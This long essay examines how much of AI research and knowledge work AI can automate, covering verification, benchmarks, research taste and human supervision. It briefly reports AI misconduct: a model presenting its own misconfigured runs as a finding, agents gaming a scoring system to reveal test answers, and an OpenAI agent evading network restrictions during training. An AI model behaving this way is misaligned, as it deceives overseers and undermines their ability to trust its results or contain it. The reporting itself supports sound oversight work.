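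How reliable a check is also depends on who does it. In NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist who works extensively with Claude, says he can judge its claims in his own field but tends to just agree with it in unfamiliar ones. Liao and colleagues found that after about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the AI's output. Within the same type of task, they followed up more often when a request required more scientific expertise.

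#### Making checks cheaper

AI can reduce the manual work that some checks require. At Enveda, another drug developer, Claude reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven more. The review took under three hours of manual work instead of more than 25. People could confirm the errors in these documents once Claude had pointed them out, whereas in the architecture project the judge had to find the flaw behind a convincing picture.

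An AI judge that scores too generously may still be useful for training. The AI judges for the Remote Labor Index ranked the models in the right order, and reinforcement learning depends more on ranking attempts correctly than on scoring them exactly. But ranking models over a whole set of projects is easier than ranking two attempts at the same project, because errors on individual projects partly cancel out.

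Researchers can also choose problems whose answers can be checked. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes looking for problems that suit the model, which led him to build a toolkit for exact calculations. The toolkit computed 30 complex integrals in particle physics, 15 of them for the first time. Choosing problems this way makes AI more productive but doesn't make other problems easier to delegate.

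### Unwritten and scattered knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. The economist David Autor used this idea to explain why computers took over bookkeepers' arithmetic long before they could do many apparently simple tasks. A programmer had to write down every rule, and nobody could do that for Autor's examples, which included cracking an egg, recognising a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and forming a hypothesis.

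Machine learning removes much of this obstacle, because a model can learn from examples without anybody stating the rules. Language models can now write persuasive paragraphs, so people's inability to explain a skill is no longer a good reason to expect that AI won't acquire it. It is a stronger reason where examples are rare. Models can train on millions of persuasive paragraphs, but perhaps only three people know why a particular laboratory stopped using a certain dataset.

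Some of an organisation's knowledge is written down but scattered. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, Slack threads and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Stronger models usually satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

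GDPx, a test that the research company SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has a similar design. In one assignment, a model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model succeeded on 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GDPval instead includes all the necessary details in the prompt, and models soon matched human experts on it. The two tests also differ in length and difficulty, so missing context may not explain the whole gap in scores.

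An employee can often make up for missing knowledge by learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems struggled to learn from experience with a complex board game. Ho had a similar difficulty when he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for Epoch AI's newsletter. He gave it earlier articles as style examples and then about forty comments in two rounds, but it introduced new problems as it fixed old ones. He concluded that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier.

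Organisations can reduce the problem by recording more of what they know and giving AI access to it. Ho himself doubts that it will be hard to give AI systems the context for his work. Many tasks may also need less expert knowledge than they seem to. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with more knowledge of a subject succeeded more often, but that the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. AI laboratories should be especially able to provide this context, since much of their work is already recorded in code, logs and messages. Those records are more likely to include decisions than the reasons for them.

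### Errors that add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, AI gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

*p*ⁿ.

An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

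Fixing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. An AI that gets one step in a hundred wrong has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task correctly if it fixes none of its mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten, the chance rises to 90%. Long tasks are therefore hardest to delegate when mistakes are difficult to notice. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

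Some mistakes also can't be undone. Ho asked an AI agent to transfer an article to Substack, a newsletter service. The footnotes were garbled, and at one point Ho saw the agent's cursor hover over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. A company may want a person to supervise such a step even if AI rarely gets it wrong.

Mertens and colleagues found that making written assignments ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 8 percentage points, whereas under the formula a 60% success rate would fall to less than 1%. A longer assignment doesn't necessarily offer more ways to fail completely, because AI may repair many of its mistakes and a long report may still be acceptable with one weak paragraph.

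Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 built a working operating system from an empty folder in eight days. It coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies that each handle part of the work), which wrote, tested and reviewed the code. Such a project would have almost no chance of success if one in every hundred steps introduced a mistake that was never corrected. But this is a single success reported by the developer, and software is unusually easy to test. A research programme of the same length might depend on an early choice that nobody could evaluate until the end.

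Success rates on individual criteria also multiply in benchmarks that require a perfect result. If each task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each criterion 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 on 3% of tasks, which is the score in AA-Briefcase. Raising the 84% to 97% would increase the score to 54%. Rapid automation could therefore soon follow a very low score on such a benchmark.

### A test on Epoch AI's own work

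Epoch AI has tested AI on its employees' own work, which combines several of these difficulties. In February 2026, Ho began by asking AI to write a newsletter article, transfer an article to Substack and Epoch AI's website, and rebuild the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. It failed all three tasks. The interface worked, but many of its predictions were wrong. The transfer, which takes Ho about two hours of dull work, went worst. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text, and another copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

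By October the test had grown to 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles, and the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI graded the results against the criteria it applies to its staff, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

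In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round with newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard for employees.

The criteria an AI meets may be the easier ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean it could do 65% of the work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run. They did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

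The test also illustrates easy-first selection. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If it removes every task that AI learns to do well, the test will always contain only tasks that AI fails, however much of the organisation's work AI has taken over. The finding that no model met the standard is good evidence that AI can't yet do all of Epoch AI's work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work is left.

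The failed transfer to Substack suggests that what people find difficult is a poor guide to which tasks will remain. Ho cites Moravec's paradox, that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy. In February he gave AI an even chance of managing each of his three tasks by early 2029 at the latest, but he didn't expect to lose his job by then, because he would move on to other work. For instance, if Claude learned to prepare better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff do, they would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the conversation. Ho thinks this shift from one bottleneck to the next can go "surprisingly far", though he expects the last ones to disappear eventually.

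## Choosing research directions

Choosing what to work on is the task in AI research that people most often expect to stay with humans. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. Other companies seem to work the same way. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment that found no sign that any of four leading AI laboratories left its research agenda or budget to agents.

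### Five decisions

Setting a research direction involves several decisions, and AI may take them over at different times. A laboratory might have a chatbot that cites nonexistent papers.

| Decision | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Picking a problem | The laboratory decides to work on invented references instead of making the chatbot faster. |
| Proposing an approach | A researcher suggests training the chatbot to admit when it is unsure. |
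| Choosing the next experiment | She tries the method on a small model first. |
| Deciding which results to trust | Invented references fall by half, so she checks whether the model simply gives fewer references. |
| Stopping a dead end | After three failed attempts, she drops the training method and has the chatbot look up every reference. |

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work machines could do. They thought choosing a research direction would be hard to automate, and so would interpreting results, which requires careful reasoning about unfamiliar situations. They disagreed about detailed planning, such as setting priorities among experiments. People already delegate some of that work, for example when a student carries out a supervisor's idea. High-level planning took up little of their time, but they considered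 it crucial to a project's productivity.

All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding, debugging and similar work. They were right about which work would be automated first but probably too cautious about the pace. Even the two most optimistic thought agents would need five years to be able to implement experiments from a plain description, but agents were doing this within two. They may also be too cautious in doubting that agents can make the harder decisions.

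In January 2026, CSET ranked the tasks of AI research in four levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. It knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels and warned that evidence of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation. Researchers have since built several tests for the ideas level, but hardly any for strategy.

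### Why these decisions may resist automation

The first obstacle is slow feedback. A program can be tested within seconds, but a researcher who picks a new problem may wait two years to find out whether it was a good choice. At that rate, she might see twenty outcomes in a forty-year career. Choosing the next experiment is easier to learn, because the result may arrive the same afternoon.

Models also have few examples to learn from, and those examples are mostly successes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, point out that researchers usually leave promising ideas that failed out of their papers. A model trained on published papers therefore learns little about directions that people tried and abandoned. This could change as agents do more research, because their logs record every failure.

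The value of a research direction also depends on what everyone else is doing. A problem that would otherwise be worth a year's work may be worth almost nothing if a larger laboratory publishes the answer next month. AI could make such duplication more common if many laboratories follow its advice. When Kanke asked four of the most capable current models to propose experiments based on the same paper, each working once alone and once as a team, all eight attempts began with the same experiment.

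Finally, choosing a goal depends partly on values. An experiment can show that one project would make a model cheaper and another would make it safer, but not which matters more. AI could still make the choice, so the role of values is more a reason for people to keep the decision than a limit on what AI can do.

### Picking problems and proposing approaches

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI's choice of research problems by comparing it with what human researchers did next. They gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI. They then compared the more than 90,000 proposals the models wrote with papers published between January and August 2026.

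Another language model compared each human paper with similar proposals on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rare agreements counted for more. If *p* is the fraction of human papers that agree with a similar human paper on some point, a match on that point has the weight

−log₂ *p*.

For example, if half of the papers share their problem with a similar paper, a match on the problem counts 1. If only one in sixteen shares its research plan, a match on the plan counts 4.

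Human papers scored only 10% to 14% on this measure when compared with each other, depending on the area. The AI proposals averaged just 18% of that human level. They often shared problems and motivations with the human researchers' work, but rarely approaches and plans. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't bring them up to the human level.

An idea that no human researcher had may still be a good one. Epoch AI notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research. To check for overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were furthest behind in expected success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. But the human papers had an advantage because researchers seldom publish approaches that failed. Several of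 the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were also small and cheap, so the study is weaker evidence about the best models.

Experts can also be wrong about an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. The table compares these scores with the ones the ideas received before they were carried out.

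| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas' final average scores were lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrate AI ideas on paper, and weaker evidence that the ideas were worse. It also tested a model from 2024.

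Kanke's October 2026 experiment used much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. Other AI agents tried to carry out all 415 proposals, each within 45 minutes on one graphics processor. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and AI reviewers found that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

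GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the proposals that went beyond the paper in this way. Current models can evidently propose many small experiments that other models rated as worth running. Only 5% of the proposals opened a new direction, but starting from an existing paper encourages small extensions.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in real research work. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher's next step sent the session off course. It then showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

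The judge preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and those of Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, in 64%.

These percentages don't mean the models choose better than Anthropic's researchers. If you looked only at a chess player's worst blunders, even a beginner would often suggest a better move. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

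A model's win rate on ordinary decisions depends on how common detours are. If it won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong choices, it would win about 24% of all decisions with one detour in ten, and 42% if half were detours. But many decisions are probably neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the test left those out.

The judge had useful information, since the end of a session often shows where the problem was. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. A Claude judge may also prefer suggestions written by Claude. The 20% result makes a very strong preference unlikely but doesn't rule out a weaker one.

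The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but may be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Kanke's study avoids one of these problems, because agents attempted every proposed experiment, including those ranked last. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that the models' rankings were better than choosing the experiment they had written down first. The models also forecast the results more accurately than a base rate would have. But fresh copies that had seen only the paper and the proposals did about as well, so searching the literature and reading the code didn't measurably improve the forecasts. With only seven papers, the study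 could have missed a modest benefit.

#### Learning to predict results

Models can get better at such predictions with training. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, even leading models did no better than chance. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past ideas and let it search earlier papers, it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

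They also compared this system with 25 experts on 45 pairs from language processing. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), a difference of only seven pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, whereas a researcher planning a year's work would think for longer and probably run a small test first.

The pairs also came from published papers, which usually report that their new method won, so a system could score well by learning to recognise the new method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and the system still scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas. The system therefore probably learned something real about which ideas work.

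*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models. All these predictions concern fully described methods and fixed benchmarks. They could help a laboratory decide which of two experiments to run first, but they don't test whether a model can decide what the laboratory should try to achieve.

### Trusting results and stopping dead ends

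Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested most of the five decisions together. They took the central questions of two then unpublished papers, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from a prediction model's training data.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with internet access, rented graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

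The agents did almost all the engineering on their own and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents' judgment failed once the first results came in.

The agents gave up promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then argued that no approach of this kind could work, with more than a hundred hours left. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

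The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An agent can apparently recognise that a paper is weak without being able to tell when to abandon the approach behind it.

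The AI reviewer's accuracy is uncertain, though, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found mostly the same weaknesses. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

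Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approaches, and the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting. The team discloses that some of its core members doubt that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, before seeing any results, twelve of the collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so they did not consider failure certain. Companies have released stronger models since, so the study is better evidence about which decisions are hard than about what the best AI can do now.

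### A project with a score to improve

Agents do much better when people have already chosen the problem and a way to score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model helps train a stronger one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

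The agents had to maximise the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers. Let *w* be the weak model's score, *c* the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers, and *s* its score when it learns from the weak model. The share recovered is

(*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*).

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the new method achieves 70%, it recovers half of the gap.

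Two human researchers spent a week adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings. Some succeeded in directions that the human researchers had expected to fail.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in judgment. The agents worked far longer and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. People chose the problem, which was unusually well suited to automation, and the small models, which took less than two hours per training run. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as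 the humans.

The best method transferred only partly to new problems, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may reflect limits of an early trial, but also says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

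The agents also found ways to cheat. In one case, an agent changed its answer to a single test question and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries, so people were still deciding which results to trust.

In August 2026, Anthropic had agents train models to do better on public benchmarks of problems such as deception. People again chose the goals and the tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that the agents' methods for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and that the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, the comparison favours the agents because it sets their best ideas against the average human idea.

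### Taste as one more capability

People draw three conclusions from this evidence. One is that research taste, the ability to judge what is worth pursuing, is just another skill AI will acquire, as Anthropic suggests. The improvement from 51% to 64% on next steps supports this, as does the success of training models to predict which ideas work.

The improvement can extend to larger decisions only if researchers find something to train models on. The most direct method is to let a model propose ideas, run the experiments and reward the ideas that work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on two problems in training language models in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on simple ideas. This is a serious limitation, since one excellent idea can be worth more than many decent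 ones.

Running real experiments is also expensive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reduces the cost by training a model on predicted results instead of real ones, which allows far more practice. But the model may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as the agents in the weak-to-strong project exploited their scoring system.

General progress alone may not make models better at choosing research directions. Zhong and colleagues found that models trained before 2026 matched human ideas better than later models, even though the later models might have been trained on some of the papers. But the sample is small, and the models differed in more than age.

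The argument is fairly convincing for decisions whose results arrive within hours or days, because a model can practise them many times. It is much more speculative for choosing a problem whose value takes years to emerge. A useful test would be to repeat Anthropic's comparison on the moments when researchers chose well. If newer models won half of those instead of 20%, it would be much harder to argue that people have better judgment.

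### Taste as the part that matters most

One objection, which Anthropic itself raises, is that taste in choosing research directions matters more than everything AI has automated so far, and that current training methods may never produce it. Anthropic grants that it is "genuinely unclear" whether they could.

Its reply is that AI rarely advances through major insights. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at.

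A rare idea can still matter a great deal. Suppose one breakthrough makes training ten times as efficient, and ninety small improvements each add 3%. Together, the small improvements multiply efficiency by about 14, so the breakthrough contributes nearly as much as all ninety. The small improvements also require someone to decide what to make larger and which failure to fix first.

Kirgis and colleagues showed that excellent engineering can produce an unpublishable paper. They say they don't know how much of the progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, the weak-to-strong project may be a better guide to the future than their own experiment. METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own suggests that judgment still matters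 inside the laboratories, too.

The claim that training can't produce taste has less support. The experts in the prediction study did no better than chance, so human judgment isn't always a high standard to meet. People may be much better at choosing their own long-term projects than at predicting benchmark results. How well an AI can choose a problem, the most important decision in the table, is almost untested, because in these studies researchers never had an AI pick one and later checked whether it was a good choice.

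If this view is right, the automated share could still get very high. Anthropic describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If setting directions made up 5% and AI took over everything else, the share would level off at 95%.

### Cheap experiments in place of taste

The third view is that AI might make up for poor taste by trying enough ideas. Anthropic suggests this possibility, and Wen and colleagues, in their report on the same weak-to-strong project, say it is debatable whether research needs taste or "just diversity".

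Suppose each idea has a probability *p* of working and an agent tries *n* independent ideas. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent whose ideas work 2% of the time has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works if it tries 100. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work 10% of the time, needs only about 20 attempts for the same chance. Her judgment saves about 80 experiments, which is $1,600 if each costs $20, a small sum for a laboratory, but $80 million if each costs $1 million.

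Ideas in the weak-to-strong project took relatively few resources to test. Even so, trying many ideas only helped much if they were really different. Agents tend to converge on similar ideas, and a hundred variations on the same idea may be little more useful than one.

Trying more ideas produces more false successes. Suppose 2 of 100 ideas work, and the test wrongly approves 5% of the others. About five bad ideas pass alongside the two good ones, so most of the apparent successes are false, and someone still has to find out which are real. Anthropic accepts this and says the main bottleneck in AI safety research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

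#### Scarce computing power

AI can make good judgment about which ideas to test more valuable. Agents can propose an idea and write the code for it with very little human time, but the computing power to run the experiment is still expensive. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with AI, now produce far more ideas than the company has the capacity to pursue.

Suppose a laboratory can run only one large experiment, and the values of the possible experiments follow a bell curve. If it picks at random, it gets an experiment of average value on average, however many ideas it has. If it can always identify the best, it gets one about 1.5 standard deviations above average when it has ten ideas, and about 3.2 when it has a thousand. Real judgment is imperfect, and if the laboratory's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, it gains half as much, or about 0.8 and 1.6 standard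 deviations. The same judgment is therefore about twice as valuable with a thousand ideas as with ten.

Laboratories can use small experiments to decide which large ones to run, but only if the small results carry over. Wen and colleagues found that methods involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, and suspect that some would work on larger ones. A laboratory that relied entirely on small tests would discard those methods and waste money on others that work only on small models.

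When computing power is scarce, choosing experiments well is more valuable, whether a person or a machine does it, so companies also have a stronger reason to train AI to do it. A system that correctly predicted which of two experiments would work better only 64% of the time could still save a lot of money if the experiments were expensive.

CSET suggests tracking how laboratories divide their computing power between experiments designed mainly by people and those designed mainly by AI, because this would indicate how far their leaders trust AI's taste in research. This would be better evidence than the number of ideas AI proposes, since a company can generate a thousand proposals with very little computing power, but even one large experiment takes computing power away from other work.

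## Tasks that people keep by choice

People may want to keep choosing the goals of AI research even if AI becomes good at it, and they keep other tasks by choice too. Better AI is enough to automate a task that people do only because AI can't. But if people keep a task that AI could do, when it is automated depends on trust, law, liability and taste, which a forecaster can't predict by extending a trend.

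| Why a person still does the task | Example | What could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can't do it | A technician sets up an unfamiliar experiment in a crowded laboratory. | Better AI or better robots |
| People don't trust AI with it | An engineer approves every change to a bank's payment software, though she rarely finds a mistake. | A long record without serious failures |
| The law requires a person | A manager confirms a dismissal that software recommended. | New legislation |
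| Someone has to answer for mistakes | A surveyor signs a report on a house, so the buyer can sue her if it is wrong. | Courts and insurers that accept another arrangement |
| Customers want a person | A couple want a human being to conduct their wedding. | A change in taste, or a large difference in price |

People often have good reason to distrust AI because it can't do a task reliably. If AI's changes to the payment software caused a failure every month, the engineer would be right to check them, and better AI would make her checks less necessary. Her checks are kept by choice only to the extent that the bank would keep them even if the AI made fewer mistakes than she does.

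### Supervision and level 5

Level 5 allows little or no human involvement, so a company that has a person approve every result will report about 0% at that level, however capable its AI is.

Suppose two laboratories use the same model, which could do 60% of their work unaided. One lets it do so and reports 60% at level 5. The other has an engineer approve each result and reports 0%. If the second laboratory drops its rule, its share immediately jumps to 60% with no change in the model. A forecaster who had only that laboratory's earlier figures, all of them zero, could not have predicted the jump.

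Anthropic's share at level 5 was zero in August 2026, probably in large part because agents working alone still do badly at open-ended research. But people could keep supervising AI long after it stopped needing supervision, which would keep the share low. Even if AI systems build their own successors, Anthropic expects people to stay involved and spend most of their effort on oversight and checking.

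Counting how often supervisors intervene is one way to tell whether people supervise an AI because it can't do the task alone or because they choose to. Anthropic says its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most open-ended coding tasks. This suggests that a growing part of the supervision is precautionary, but interventions would also fall if supervisors had stopped reading the code. A company could check by planting known mistakes in the AI's work and counting how many its supervisors catch.

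### Code review and the automated reviewer

Supervision can limit how much work gets done. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. If a team can review 2,000 lines a day and its AI writes 8,000, the other 6,000 wait. The team could merge them unread, so the limit comes from the team's choice about how many bugs to risk.

Anthropic responded by automating part of the review. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can enter the codebase. Anthropic also tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai.

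That is a good reason to use an automated reviewer alongside people, but a much weaker reason to replace them, because the test included only bugs that the engineers had missed. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and engineers find 90. If the automated reviewer finds a third of the other ten, about seven bugs remain. If it instead works alone and finds only 80% of the bugs that engineers would have found, it misses another 18, and about 25 remain. Anthropic's figure of a third is also consistent with a better or worse result for the reviewer working alone.

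Someone also has to check the reviewer, because when Claude both writes and reviews code, it may overlook the same kind of mistake both times. Suppose the writer leaves a serious bug in 10% of changes. A reviewer that misses 10% of these lets through one bad change for every 100 changes written. If it misses half of them because it shares the writer's blind spots, it lets through five.

Engineers can estimate this rate by inspecting a random sample of approved changes. If they inspect 100 and find no serious bug, the true rate is probably below 3%. At 1,000 changes a day, that could still mean almost 30 with serious bugs. To lower the limit to 0.3%, they would need to inspect about 1,000 changes and find no serious bug. The sample size depends on how much certainty they want and hardly at all on how much code the AI writes, so the human work could stay constant while output grew. Review would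 no longer be much of a bottleneck, but it would still need people.

### OpenAI's pause

Companies can also take work back from AI. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a training exercise. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the company stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, a term it defined broadly. Without tools, a model can still suggest an experiment but can't run it. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap in its restrictions was closed and had tried again to break its own defences.

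OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company announced the restart on 23 October and now bars internet access during training. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

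A pause like this can distort measurements of how the automated share of work changes over time. Suppose AI leads 26% of a laboratory's work and all of that work depends on the paused models. An 11-day pause in a 30-day month would lower the monthly average to about 16%, and a forecaster might mistake the drop for a sign that automation is reaching its limit. The real effect would probably be smaller, because staff could switch to weaker models.

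More interruptions seem likely. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause was the company's second in three months and that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### Laws that require a person

California's Senate Bill 947 requires a person to take part in some decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading,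 the employer can't use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result.

The law allows employers to automate hiring and promotion. It exempts some work under federal aviation, defence and space rules. It also exempts employees whose union has explicitly waived the law in an agreement that protects them from management by algorithm.

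The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $60, an employer who considered only this penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of being caught was below 12%. Courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which makes skipping it riskier.

California still lets employers automate the jobs themselves, but a companion law will require some of them to disclose it. From January 2027, employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff must also state whether automation caused it and which job functions they are automating, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The state will publish summaries of these notices, which could become a useful source of data on automation. Another new law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace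 a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decision, but it instead requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces this provision. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists the abilities overseers must have, including interpreting the output correctly, overriding it and stopping the system.

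This duty doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank's system could assess thousands of loan applications a day while one employee monitors it and can stop it. This arrangement might count as level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, though not under the stricter definition.

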